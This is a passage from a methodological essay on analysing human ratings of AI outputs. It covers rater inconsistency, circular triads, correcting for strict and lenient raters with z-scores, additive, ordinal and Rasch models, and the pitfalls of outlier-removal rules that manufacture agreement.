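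The scores and choices also came from different people, with 13 in each group. Dsouza and Kovatchev avoided that problem by having the same students do both, but separating noise from a real effect of the format would also require having people do each format twice. If they contradicted their original scores as often when scoring again as when choosing, noise alone could explain the contradictions.

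Whether people score responses or choose between them can affect which system looks best. Bansal and colleagues built two improved versions of Alpaca, one using an AI model's scores and the other using its choices. When people chose between responses, the version built from choices gained 11.2 percentage points over plain Alpaca in win rate against an older OpenAI model, and the version built from scores gained 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the version built from choices gained 4.3 points and the version built from scores gained 5. That 0.7-point difference is too small to show that the order reversed, but the version built from choices no longer had a clear advantage.

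An overall score can also seem to contradict the scores for separate criteria, but this counts against a rater only if the criteria cover everything the overall question asks about. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, the least similar pairs averaged 2.13 for overall similarity, 2.62 for meaning and 2.72 for form. The overall figure is lower than any weighted average of meaning and form could be. However, the raters had given their overall scores a day earlier, under instructions that also mentioned tone and the overall takeaway, so they were answering a broader question. Consistent scores aren't strong evidence of care either, because the halo effect also makes a rater's scores agree.

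### Circular triads

Three choices by one rater form a circular triad if they go round in a loop, with A over B, B over C and C over A. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith worked out how to count these loops from the number of times each response wins. If a rater compares every pair among n responses, the number of circular triads is

d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ × Σ(wins²)

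Suppose a rater compares five responses, and they win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. The squares add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 26, so d = 15 − 13 = 2. Kendall's coefficient of consistency compares this with the largest possible number of loops. For odd n, it is

1 − 24d/(n³ − n)

which gives 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. (For even n, the denominator is n³ − 4n.) A coefficient of 1 means no loops, and 0 means as many as possible.

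A coefficient of 0.6 is hard to interpret because it could result from one mistaken click or from random clicking. In one set of choices with these wins, A beats everything, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. Both loops include the choice of E over B, so if that choice was a mistake, the other nine fit a perfect ranking. A rater clicking at random would average 2.5 loops among five responses, for a coefficient of 0.5, and would have two or fewer loops 47% of the time.

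The coefficient expected from random clicking falls as the number of responses rises, from 0.3 with eight responses to 0.14 with twenty. Researchers should therefore compare a rater's coefficient with the one expected from random choices among the same number of responses. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people like to see labels on maps, used software that calculates the expected number of loops.

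Under the same assumptions as before, a loop can happen in two ways. The rater makes two right choices and one wrong one, or one right choice and two wrong ones. The total probability is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

A good rater, who picks the better response in each pair with probability p = 0.8, has a 16% chance of producing a loop (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) when comparing three responses. The chance is 25% for a rater who clicks at random. Five responses contain ten sets of three, so the good rater averages 1.6 loops and the random rater 2.5.

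Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking for loops instead of repeating questions, so that researchers don't have to pay for the same judgement twice or worry about raters getting tired. He considers the method unsuitable when ties aren't allowed, because random answers then avoid a loop 75% of the time. When ties are allowed, random answers are consistent in only 13 of 27 cases, or 48%.

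For forced choices, a triad tests consistency as well as a repeat does once both are corrected for chance. A good rater avoids loops in 84% of triads, which is (0.84 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.36 of the way from chance to perfect consistency. For repeats, the same correction gives (0.68 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.36. Both formulas reduce to (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the rater chooses correctly in each comparison.

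Many studies contain no triads to test, which is a greater limitation. A triad requires a rater to judge all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, so a study of two systems with one response each has none. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the coefficient from whatever complete triads exist. If a rater sees a random half of the pairs, only one triad in eight will be complete. Amidei also suggests software that skips the third comparison when the first two imply its answer. This saves time but assumes that the rater is consistent, which researchers may want to test.

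### Loops without carelessness

Careful raters can produce loops when responses are nearly equal. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), a study of augmented reality, notes that loops are frequent among similar items. Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They had 30 judgements for each question (15 pairs in two orders) and counted how many would have to change to leave a consistent ranking. The average was 2.2 when the answers differed widely in quality and 6.5 when they were close. Pairs whose verdict changed with the order account for at least 2.2 of these changes in the first case and 5.0 in the second. Loops can therefore account for almost none of the changes in the first case and at most about 1.5 in the second.

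A loop can also come from sensible judgements on several criteria, as *ELSPR* (2025) explains in a discussion of LLM judges. In the table, each row ranks the same three responses from best to worst.

| Row | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

A rater who compares responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and always picks the one that is better on two of the three, can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The rater has produced a loop while applying one rule throughout and making no mistakes. Amidei therefore considers loops a poor test of consistency when the criterion is as general as overall quality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for loops in language models' choices, which may mix several orderings that are each consistent.

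If the rows are three raters, each has a consistent ranking, but the majority still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With three raters and three responses, a majority loop like this occurs in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%. Loops become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, in its model of how preferences vary, the probability of at least one majority loop approaches 100%. Researchers should count loops separately for each rater before pooling the choices, because a loop in the pooled data is not evidence that any rater was careless.

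Sometimes many raters share the same loop. The augmented reality study points out that people can agree closely with one another even when each person's own answers are inconsistent. Random clicking is very unlikely to produce a shared loop, so researchers should look for the cause in the responses or the wording of the question.

### Removing an answer, removing a rater or recording a near-tie

Most contradictions are best recorded as near-ties. If a rater chooses A and later B, researchers can count half a win for each. If a rater scores the same response 70 and then 60, they can use the average, 65. Dropping contradictory answers makes preferences look clearer than they are. After finding low self-agreement on "slightly better" judgements, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its system for predicting people's preferences only on "much better" ones. The system predicted 72.8% of those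 correctly, but that figure doesn't apply to users' slighter preferences.

Removing a single answer requires evidence from outside the loop, such as a response that failed to load, a choice made in one second or a rater's report of a misclick, because the loop doesn't show which of its three choices was wrong. Deleting answers until no loops remain would also make careless work look careful. Even if a rater compared five responses by clicking at random, changing at most three of the ten choices can always produce a consistent ranking.

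Removing a rater for a few contradictions can do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a fifth of judgements came from random clickers, and the study needed 1,225 judgements to detect the better system's lead. Suppose the researchers apply the rule of seven matching answers out of ten, and the good raters have p = 0.8. The share of random clickers falls from 20% to 7%, but the rule removes 49% of all raters, so the study has to collect about 1,760 judgements, not counting the repeats.

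The rule works much better when the repeated pairs differ clearly in quality. If careful raters pick the better response 95% of the time, they repeat their answer on about 90% of pairs, and 99% of them pass. However, 17% of random clickers still pass, so known-answer items separate the two groups better when the researchers know which response should win.

Excluding inconsistent raters can also change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. For 18.6% of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful.

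Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Part of this effect may be arithmetic, because a rater who gives every request 100 can never contradict themselves. A consistency filter would keep that rater and might remove one who tried to make finer distinctions. It would also keep a rater who made up a random ranking and stuck to it, an example adapted from Pokharel and colleagues.

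Researchers should therefore exclude a rater only if the rater contradicts themselves about as often as someone clicking at random would, on pairs that other raters find easy, and if separate evidence, such as failed attention checks or impossibly fast answers, also suggests random clicking. They should set the threshold in advance, as with any exclusion rule. If many otherwise careful raters contradict themselves on the same items, the researchers should rewrite the question and keep the raters.

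## Putting raters on a common scale

A strict rater can distort a comparison even if they read every response, pass every check and never contradict themselves. Suppose two raters score responses from systems A and B on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Rater | Scores for system A | Scores for system B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80, 84, 82 | 90 |
| Harsh | 30 | 44, 40, 42 |

Both raters prefer B to A. On average, the lenient rater scores B 8 points higher and the harsh rater scores it 12 points higher. A has the higher raw average, 69 to B's 54, only because the lenient rater scored three of A's four responses.

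Equal assignment would have prevented this, but studies lose some raters and exclude others, so the mix of raters is often uneven by the end. The methods below try to correct for the imbalance, starting with the simplest.

### Subtracting the mean, z-scores, rescaling and ranks

The simplest correction for severity is to subtract each rater's mean from each of that rater's scores:

adjusted score = score − rater's mean

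The lenient rater's mean is 84, so their scores become −4, 0 and −2 for A and +6 for B. The harsh rater's mean is 39, so theirs become −9 for A and +5, +1 and +3 for B. A now averages −3.75 and B averages +3.75. The telecommunications standard ITU-T P.913 also recommends removing each rater's bias from ratings of video and sound, as Nawała, Janowski and colleagues (2020) mention in *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P–P Plot*.

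This method assumes that all raters received equally good responses on average and used the same amount of the scale. The first assumption is false here, so the method puts B's lead at 7.5 points instead of about 10. Three responses from the worse system pulled the lenient rater's mean down, and three from the better system pulled the harsh rater's mean up. The method therefore removed part of the difference between the systems along with the difference between the raters.

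Multiplication, like subtraction, can give raters equal means. Riley and colleagues tested multiplying each translator's scores by a constant, where the scores were weighted totals of the errors the translator had marked. This makes sense for error counts because a strict rater tends to find more errors in a bad translation than in a good one. They also tested a version that gave more weight to translators who marked more errors, on the theory that experts seldom invent errors but often miss them.

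Z-scores correct for spread as well as severity:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

The standard deviations in the example are 4.32 for the lenient rater and 6.22 for the harsh one (dividing by n − 1, as is usual for a sample). The lenient rater's z-scores are −0.93, 0 and −0.46 for A and +1.39 for B. The harsh rater's are −1.45 for A and +0.80, +0.16 and +0.48 for B. The mean z-score across both raters is +0.71 for B and −0.71 for A.

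Correcting for spread can matter even when every rater scores every response. If one rater's scores range from 0 to 100 and another's from 40 to 65, the first has about four times as much influence on a plain average. Z-scores give them equal influence, but using them assumes that the responses each rater saw varied equally in quality.

Min-max rescaling stretches each rater's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and their highest becomes 100:

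rescaled score = 100 × (score − rater's lowest) / (rater's highest − rater's lowest)

A then averages 15 and B averages 89. The method assumes that all raters' worst responses were equally bad and their best equally good, and each rater's rescaling depends entirely on their lowest and highest scores. If the lenient rater had typed 8 instead of 80 for one of A's responses, the rescaled scores of A's other two responses would have risen from 40 and 20 to 93 and 90.

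Ranks avoid that problem. Each rater's lowest score becomes 1, the next 2 and so on, with tied scores sharing their average rank. A's average rank is 1.75 and B's is 3.25, and typing 8 instead of 80 would not have changed either average. But ranks ignore distances, so a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of 30. A rater who sees no real differences also ends up with as wide a range of ranks as everyone else.

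The table compares these results with those of the additive model, described below. The units differ, so only the order of the two systems can be compared across all the rows.

| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 69 | 54 |
| Subtracting the rater's mean | −3.75 | +3.75 |
| Z-scores | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Min-max rescaling | 15 | 89 |
| Ranks (4 is best) | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Additive model | 56.5 | 66.5 |

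### How z-scores fail

Z-scores are popular because they are easy to calculate and need no statistical model. They can do harm in five ways.

Z-scores fail worst when a rater happens to receive only excellent responses. Suppose this rater gives scores of 88, 90, 92 and 94, while an equally strict colleague receives only poor responses and gives 38, 40, 42 and 44. Both sets of scores become −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16. The best of the poor responses now scores well above the worst of the excellent ones, and the evidence that one set was better is lost. Subtracting the mean, rescaling and ranking have the same flaw.

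Z-scores can also amplify the noise from careless raters. A rater who gives almost everything about 70, with random variation of a point or two, does little harm to a raw average. Z-scoring divides by that rater's tiny standard deviation, which makes the random variation as large as an attentive rater's real distinctions. Suppose an attentive rater's scores have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, while a careless rater's have a standard deviation of 1.5 and no relation to quality. Averaging their raw scores gives a correlation of 0.80 with quality, but averaging their z-scores gives only 0.57. Removing careless raters first helps, but some will pass any check.

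A rater's mean and standard deviation are unreliable when calculated from few ratings. If a rater's true standard deviation is 15, the value calculated from four ratings will fall between about 4 and 26 in 95% of cases. With 40 ratings, the range narrows to about 12 to 18. If a rater gives only two ratings and they differ, the z-scores are always −0.71 and +0.71, whether the ratings were one point apart or 50.

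Short scales also cause difficulty because the spread of a rater's scores depends partly on the rater's severity. Nawała and colleagues show that on a five-point scale, scores that average 3 can have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of up to 4, but scores that average 1.5 can have a variance of at most 1.75. Very strict and very lenient raters will therefore often have small standard deviations because their scores are near an end of the scale, and converting those scores to z-scores magnifies the few distinctions they make.

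A z-score doesn't show whether a response was good. Each rater's z-scores always average zero, so studies of ten excellent systems and ten terrible ones can produce identical results. A developer deciding whether a new model is good enough to release needs the original scores, or at least an adjustment that keeps the original units.

### Two studies that used z-scores

Raters can differ so much in the spread of their scores that some correction is hard to avoid. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 14 people judged how manipulative chatbots were in simulated conversations. They scored each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10, so a conversation's total could reach 150. Some raters' totals ranged from 0 to 120, and even raters who scored the same conversations used the scale differently. Yue and colleagues converted each rater's totals to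 z-scores before comparing them with an LLM judge's scores, and found a correlation of 0.459.

The conditions were favourable for z-scoring. Each rater scored 240 conversations, enough for a stable mean and standard deviation. These included equal numbers from each of six models and five kinds of scenario, so no rater was likely to have received an unusually manipulative set. Yue and colleagues call the correlation strong evidence that the judge and the raters were consistent. That seems generous, since a correlation of 0.459 means that either set of scores accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other. Z-scores also can't show whether the judge and the raters agreed on how much manipulation there was overall.

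*TANGOFLUX* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) used z-scores to compare four systems that generate sound from a written description. At least four people rated each clip from 0 to 100 for sound quality and for relevance to the description. The new system, TangoFlux, averaged z-scores of 0.25 for quality and 0.69 for relevance, while the weakest system, AudioLDM 2, averaged −0.30 and −0.49.

The researchers also ranked the systems by their original scores and by Elo scores (a rating method borrowed from chess), which they calculated by turning the z-scores into pairwise results. All three methods put the systems in the same order for relevance, and also for quality, except that two systems tied on average rank. This agreement is reassuring but unsurprising, because each rater heard all four systems' clips for the same 20 prompts, so severity affected every system equally. Converting a rater's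 scores to z-scores also never changes which of two clips that rater scored higher.

### Estimating raters and systems together

The additive model solves the problem that made mean subtraction understate B's lead. It estimates the effects of raters and systems at the same time:

score = rater's level + system's effect + noise

Software finds the values that minimise the squared errors. If A's effect is set to zero, the solution for the example is a level of 81.5 for the lenient rater, a level of 31.5 for the harsh one and an effect of +10 for B. The model therefore predicts scores of 81.5 for A and 91.5 for B from the lenient rater, and 31.5 for A and 41.5 for B from the harsh one. For a rater halfway between the two, it predicts 56.5 for A and 66.5 for B, in the original units. The raters' means differ by 45 points, but the estimated difference in severity is 50 because the harsh rater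 scored more of the better system's responses.

The additive model assumes that any two raters differ by the same number of points on every response, so it doesn't correct for differences in spread. It also needs the raters' work to overlap. Without the 30 and the 90, the lenient rater would have scored only A and the harsh rater only B, and the model would have no single solution. Subtracting each rater's mean would still produce an answer, a tie at zero, with no sign that anything was wrong. This is a good reason to prefer the additive model even when the extra arithmetic seems unnecessary.

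With many raters, some of whom scored only a few responses, a mixed-effects model is usually better. It treats the raters as a sample from a larger population whose severities follow a bell curve, and does the same for prompts. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, describe a version that also lets each rater and each text favour particular systems:

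score = system + rater's severity + rater's preference for that system + text's difficulty + text's effect on that system + noise

The model is cautious about raters with little data. In a simple case, it estimates severity as

n / (n + σ²/τ²) × rater's average deviation

where n is the number of ratings, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the standard deviation of severity among raters. Suppose σ is 20, τ is 10, and a rater's scores average 20 points below what the model would otherwise expect. With four ratings, the model treats the rater as only 10 points stricter than average. With 40, the figure rises to about 18. This stops a few odd scores from causing a large correction, but it has a cost. If the rater with four ratings really is 20 points stricter, half of that strictness remains in the scores of whichever systems they rated.

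A mixed-effects model also estimates uncertainty more realistically. In the example, an ordinary additive model puts B's lead at 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 14, but that interval applies only to these two raters. They favoured B by 8 and 12 points, and two numbers are a very weak basis for predicting what other raters would prefer. An interval that allows for raters' different preferences runs from about −15 to 35.

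### Models for ordered categories

Apart from ranking, all of these methods assume that the steps between neighbouring scores are equal. An ordinal model assumes only that a higher score is better. It supposes that the rater has a continuous impression of quality, which thresholds divide into categories. In the version that Howcroft and Rieser use, called ordered probit, the probability of a score k is

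P(score = k) = Φ(τₖ − q) − Φ(τₖ₋₁ − q)

Here q is the sum of the effects of the system, rater and text, τₖ is the threshold between scores k and k + 1, and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The software estimates the thresholds from the data, and they don't have to be equally spaced.

The ordinal model's practical advantage over the additive model is greatest near the ends of the scale. Suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at −2, −1, 0 and 1, and a strict rater's impressions centre on q = 0 for system A and q = 1 for system B. This rater's scores will average 3.48 for A and 4.32 for B, a gap of 0.84. A lenient rater whose impressions are all 2 units higher will average 4.82 and 4.98, a gap of only 0.16, because most of their scores are already 5. The additive model assumes the same gap for both raters, so it will be wrong about both. The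 ordinal model can explain both gaps with the same one-unit difference in quality.

Something similar happens if the opening example's scores are grouped into five categories of about 20 points each. All the lenient rater's scores become 5. The harsh rater's become 2 for A and 3 for each of B's responses. The additive model treats the lenient rater's identical scores as evidence that the systems are equal, and halves the harsh rater's one-point gap to 0.5. An ordinal model treats them as compatible with B being better, since responses of different quality can both be above the top threshold. (Eight ratings are far too few to fit such a model in practice. With no overlap between the harsh rater's scores for A and B, the estimated gap would grow without limit.)

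The ordinal model assumes that impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for every system. The basic version also assumes that all raters share the same thresholds apart from their overall severity. A scale from 0 to 100 would have 100 thresholds to estimate, so researchers either group the scores or use a linear model.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have dealt with strict and lenient markers for much longer than AI researchers have, and one of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model. "Facets" are the things that influence a score, such as the response, the criterion and the rater. For each pair of neighbouring scores, the model estimates the odds that a rater gives the higher one:

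log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = quality − criterion's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold k

Suppose a response has a quality of 1, and the criterion's difficulty and the threshold between 3 and 4 are both 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −1, the right-hand side is 2, so the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are about 7.4 to 1. For a strict rater with a severity of +1, the right-hand side is 0, so the odds are even. Because responses, criteria and raters share one scale, a researcher can compare them directly. Here the two raters differ by 2, which is twice the difference between this response and an average one.

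These units mean little to most readers, but researchers can convert them back to the original marking scale. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, uses that scale to report a "fair average" for each writer, which is the model's predicted score from a rater of average severity. The 56.5 and 66.5 in the additive example are the same kind of figure.

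The Rasch approach differs from other ordinal models in how researchers respond to poor fit. Most statisticians would make the model more flexible. According to Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, Rasch researchers keep the model fixed and treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured. A rater whose scores the model predicts badly may be careless or may be judging a different quality.

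The thresholds can also reveal a faulty scale. Each threshold should be higher than the last, since it should take more to earn "strongly agree" than "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol describe a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated with ten questions about hate speech. The genocide question originally had five answers, but the thresholds did not work properly for human raters, so the collection's creators reduced the answers to two. When nine language models answered the original questions, their thresholds for the violence question were out of order. The models agreed with one another quite closely, so a check of agreement alone would have missed the problem.

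The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's strictness stays the same throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that even more flexible versions usually ignore the order in which a rater worked and assume the rater is equally strict on every subject. But strictness can change as raters tire or learn the scale, and it can differ between subjects when raters have particular tastes, so it is worth checking the fit before trusting the results. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applied the model to ratings of summaries and checked how far the model's predictions were from the actual scores, whether it reliably separated good summaries from bad ones, and whether raters had used all five categories.

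Elaborate models can also produce striking results that are hard to trust. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. T5 ranked first among the language models on raw averages. After a Rasch adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries.

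Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the models, partly because severe raters scored one of the human-feedback models. One rater in particular was strict and tended to stay in the middle of the scale. But most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so nearly the same mix of raters should have scored every model. Differences in severity should have largely cancelled out, which makes such a large change in the models' ranking surprising.

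A likelier cause is that the researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each source because they could not get a joint model to work. Separate models don't automatically share a zero point, so a quality of 1 in one may not equal a quality of 1 in another. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish rightly describe the study as a proof of concept. The method may be sound, but this study isn't good evidence that the human-feedback models were better than T5.

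### Are the steps between scores equal?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether it is valid to average scores on a scale such as 1 to 5, though most do it. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on machine-written text treated the steps between such scores as equal, and only one gave a reason.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that averaging ordered categories is a serious mistake because it distorts the estimated differences between systems and can reverse them. They add that collecting more ratings doesn't help, and recommend a many-facet Rasch model instead. Their study concerns LLM judges, but the argument applies equally to people.

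A system can have a higher average rating than another but save users less time. Suppose that, on the five-point usefulness scale from the repaired question above, a response scoring 5 saves the user 20 minutes, a 3 saves 12 minutes and a 2 saves 2 minutes. If half of system A's responses score 5 and half score 2, A averages 3.5 and saves 11 minutes per request. If all of system B's responses score 3, B averages 3.0 but saves 12 minutes. An ordinal model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the ratings contain no information about minutes. It replaces the assumption of equal steps with an assumption about bell curves, and the researcher would still have to find out what each score is worth to users.

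Howcroft and Rieser argue that ordinal models also detect real differences more often. They fitted ordinal models to existing ratings of machine-written text and used the results to simulate experiments comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and three or ten ratings per text. They analysed each simulated experiment with both a linear and an ordinal mixed-effects model. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect the difference, and with 50 texts per system it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100.

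If that held generally, researchers could halve the cost of many studies by changing one line of code, but there are reasons to expect a smaller saving. Howcroft and Rieser generated the data from an ordinal model, so the ordinal analysis had the advantage of matching the data exactly. Every difference they simulated was real, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ordinal model also produces more false positives. That matters because the software for the two models calculated p-values differently. Howcroft and Rieser also accept that simpler models may be enough when differences between systems are large.

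The usual objection to these adjustments is that simple averages work well when the design is balanced. If each rater in the opening example had scored two responses from each system at their usual levels, A would have averaged 56 and B 66, the same 10-point gap that the additive model gives. Real data give this objection some support. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only "weakly", because the largest improvements came in study designs that they advise against.

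A balanced design removes the effect of rater severity, but it doesn't make the steps between scale points equal. There is some evidence that assuming equal steps often does little harm. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared scores with rankings, which don't need this assumption, and found that the two put systems in compatible orders. The study still used ordinal mixed-effects models to test which differences were statistically significant, so it doesn't justify ignoring the problem.

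The simulation by Katoch and colleagues is also consistent with the reply. They compared 30 simulated systems under six schedules, and their corrected model had the largest advantage where the schedule was uneven. In those cases, simple averages stayed well short of the true ranking even with the most data they tried. But their model corrected for several biases at once, so we can't tell from the simulation how much of the gain came from dropping the assumption of equal steps, and uneven schedules may well have been the main problem.

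A simple check also makes much of the dispute unnecessary. It compares, for each score, the share of each system's ratings at or above that score. For example, the shares might be as follows.

| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 95% | 90% |
| 3 or more | 80% | 75% |
| 4 or more | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 15% |

A leads in every row, so A will have the higher average no matter how large the steps are, as long as a higher score is always worth more. If B led in one row, the result would depend on the size of that step, and the researcher would have to justify the values chosen. The check assumes that both systems had a similar mix of raters, and narrow leads may be due to chance. In a well-balanced study, the researcher can use it to answer, without any modelling, the main objection to averaging.

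### Which method to use

When every rater has scored every system equally often, raw averages are the best starting point. They are easy to understand, they keep the original units, and differences in rater severity cancel out when systems are compared. A mixed-effects model is still useful for calculating the uncertainty. If some raters use far more of the scale than others, researchers can repeat the analysis with z-scores, provided each rater has scored a few dozen responses and the overall quality of the responses is similar from rater to rater. If this changes the order of the systems, the researchers should report that the ranking depends on which raters' scores count most.

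When the mix of raters is uneven but their work overlaps, an additive model is the minimum. It should be a mixed-effects model if there are many raters who each scored only a few responses. On scales of about seven points or fewer, an ordinal version is worth the extra effort if many scores are at the top or bottom, if the systems are close, or if the check above shows that the result depends on the size of the steps between points. The many-facet Rasch model suits studies with several criteria, or long projects whose managers want to monitor individual raters and find faults in the scale.

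Researchers should choose the main method before they see which system it favours, because trying all seven gives them more chances to find a result they like. If responses were not assigned at random, and strict and lenient raters scored entirely separate sets, none of the seven methods can correct for the difference in strictness. The easiest remedy is to have both groups score some of the same responses.

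## Removing outlying ratings and raters

Normalisation shifts or stretches all of a rater's scores together, so it can't correct a single wrong score, such as an 8 typed for an 80, or help with a rater whose scores are unrelated to the responses. To find both, researchers usually look for outliers, meaning ratings or raters far from what they would expect given the other data.

A rating can be far from the others without being wrong. *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience* (2014) cites Hawkins's definition of an outlier as an observation far enough from the others to "arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". A slip of the mouse or a page that failed to load is a different mechanism from judging a response, but a rater with unusual taste is still judging the response.

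### Odd ratings

Suppose five equally strict raters give one response 70, 72, 75, 78 and 20. The mean is 63, which is lower than four of the five scores, and the median is 72. A common rule removes any rating more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. The standard deviation is 24.2 and the 20 is 43 points below the mean, so it is 43/24.2 = 1.77 standard deviations away and the rule does not remove it.

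The rule would have kept any other fifth score too, because an outlier inflates the standard deviation that the rule uses as its yardstick. Among n ratings, none can lie further from the mean than

(n − 1) / √n

standard deviations. For five ratings the limit is 1.79. Even a score of 0 instead of 20 would have been only 1.78 standard deviations away. The table shows how many ratings a response needs before each threshold can flag anything.

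| Threshold in standard deviations | Fewest ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 11 |
| 3.29 | 13 |
| 4.47 | 22 |

The last two thresholds come from the telecommunications guidance described below. With three raters per response, as is common, none of these rules can remove a rating.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids this problem. It is the median of the ratings' distances from their own median. In the example those distances are 2, 0, 3, 6 and 52, so the MAD is 3. Multiplying it by 1.48 gives about 4.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The rating of 20 is almost 12 of these units from the median, far beyond the usual cut-off of 3 or 3.5.

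With few ratings, however, the MAD rule flags ordinary scores too easily. If the scores are 70, 72, 73, 74 and 80, the MAD is 1 and the 80 is 4.7 scaled MADs above the median, although nothing about it looks wrong. On a five-point scale, scores of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 have a MAD of zero, so the rule would flag both the 5 and the 3. The rule works best on long scales with ten or more ratings per response.

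A different weakness of box-plot rules is that their results depend on how quartiles are defined. The rules flag scores that lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the lower and upper quartiles) below the lower quartile or above the upper one. For the scores 20, 70, 72, 75 and 78, one common definition gives quartiles of 70 and 75, so the rule flags the 20, while another gives 45 and 76.5, so the rule keeps it. Two researchers using different software could therefore clean the same data differently.

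A flagged rating is worth checking before it is deleted. The rating of 20 may have come from the only rater who noticed that the response recommended a dangerous dose. In a study of accuracy, that would be the most valuable of the five ratings, and deleting it would raise the average from 63 to 73.75. A comment from the rater, or a record showing that they answered in one second, is better evidence for deciding whether to keep the rating than its distance from the others.

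When raters choose between options or answer yes or no, an outlying rating can only be a lone dissent. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) uses only items with at least four ratings, because with three the dissenter might have clicked on the wrong answer. Researchers can estimate how many dissents are misclicks. If raters misclick 1% of the time, about 3% of items with three raters will contain a misclick. If a third of the items have a lone dissenter, misclicks explain fewer than one in ten of those dissents.

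### Rules that manufacture agreement

Some cleaning rules remove a rating whether or not anything is odd about it. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) built the FED dataset from 124 conversations, some between a person and one of two chatbots and some between people. Five workers answered each question, such as whether a response was interesting or understandable. Mehri and Eskenazi then removed the label furthest from the mean of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away.

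This rule removes a label every time the five are not all equal. Let D be the largest distance from the mean. None of the five squared distances exceeds D², so they add up to at most 5D². The standard deviation s is the square root of that sum divided by 4, so

s ≤ √(5D²/4) ≈ 1.12 × D, and therefore D ≥ 0.89 × s

The furthest of five labels is always at least 0.89 standard deviations from the mean, well over the 0.5 that the rule requires. (The minimum is 1 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by 5 rather than 4.) For labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the 1 and the 5 are equally far from the mean, and removing one of them would move the mean from 3 to either 3.5 or 2.5.

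Such a rule raises measured agreement even when the ratings are random. Suppose five people answer a yes/no question by tossing coins. The labels split 4–1 in 10 of the 32 possible outcomes, which the rule makes unanimous, and 3–2 in another 20, which it reduces to 3–1. Average agreement between pairs of raters rises from 50% to 69%, and the share of unanimous questions rises from 6% to 38%.

Mehri and Eskenazi measured agreement after removing labels, by correlating each label with the mean label for the same question. The correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, which they took as a sign that the workers had understood the questions well. According to their text, the mean includes the worker's own label, but according to a table caption it does not. If the workers had tossed coins, the removal rule would have raised the correlation from about 0.45 to 0.73 with the worker's own label included,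 and from 0 to 0.49 without it. The workers were clearly not tossing coins, since they called the responses understandable in at least 94% of the remaining answers. But the published correlations almost certainly overstate how well the workers agreed.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) describes how NVIDIA applied a similar rule to rated responses meant for training models. Up to five people rated each response, and NVIDIA kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Its contractor also removed raters it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. In total, about half of the ratings were discarded. Among five yes/no labels, at least three are always identical, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement even if raters answered at random. Even on a five-point scale, five random ratings include three within one point of one another 89% of the time.

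At least two people reviewed every HelpSteer2 rating, so agreement wasn't the only safeguard. Training a model may also require a single score for each response. But when ratings are selected for agreement, their agreement is not evidence that the raters were careful.

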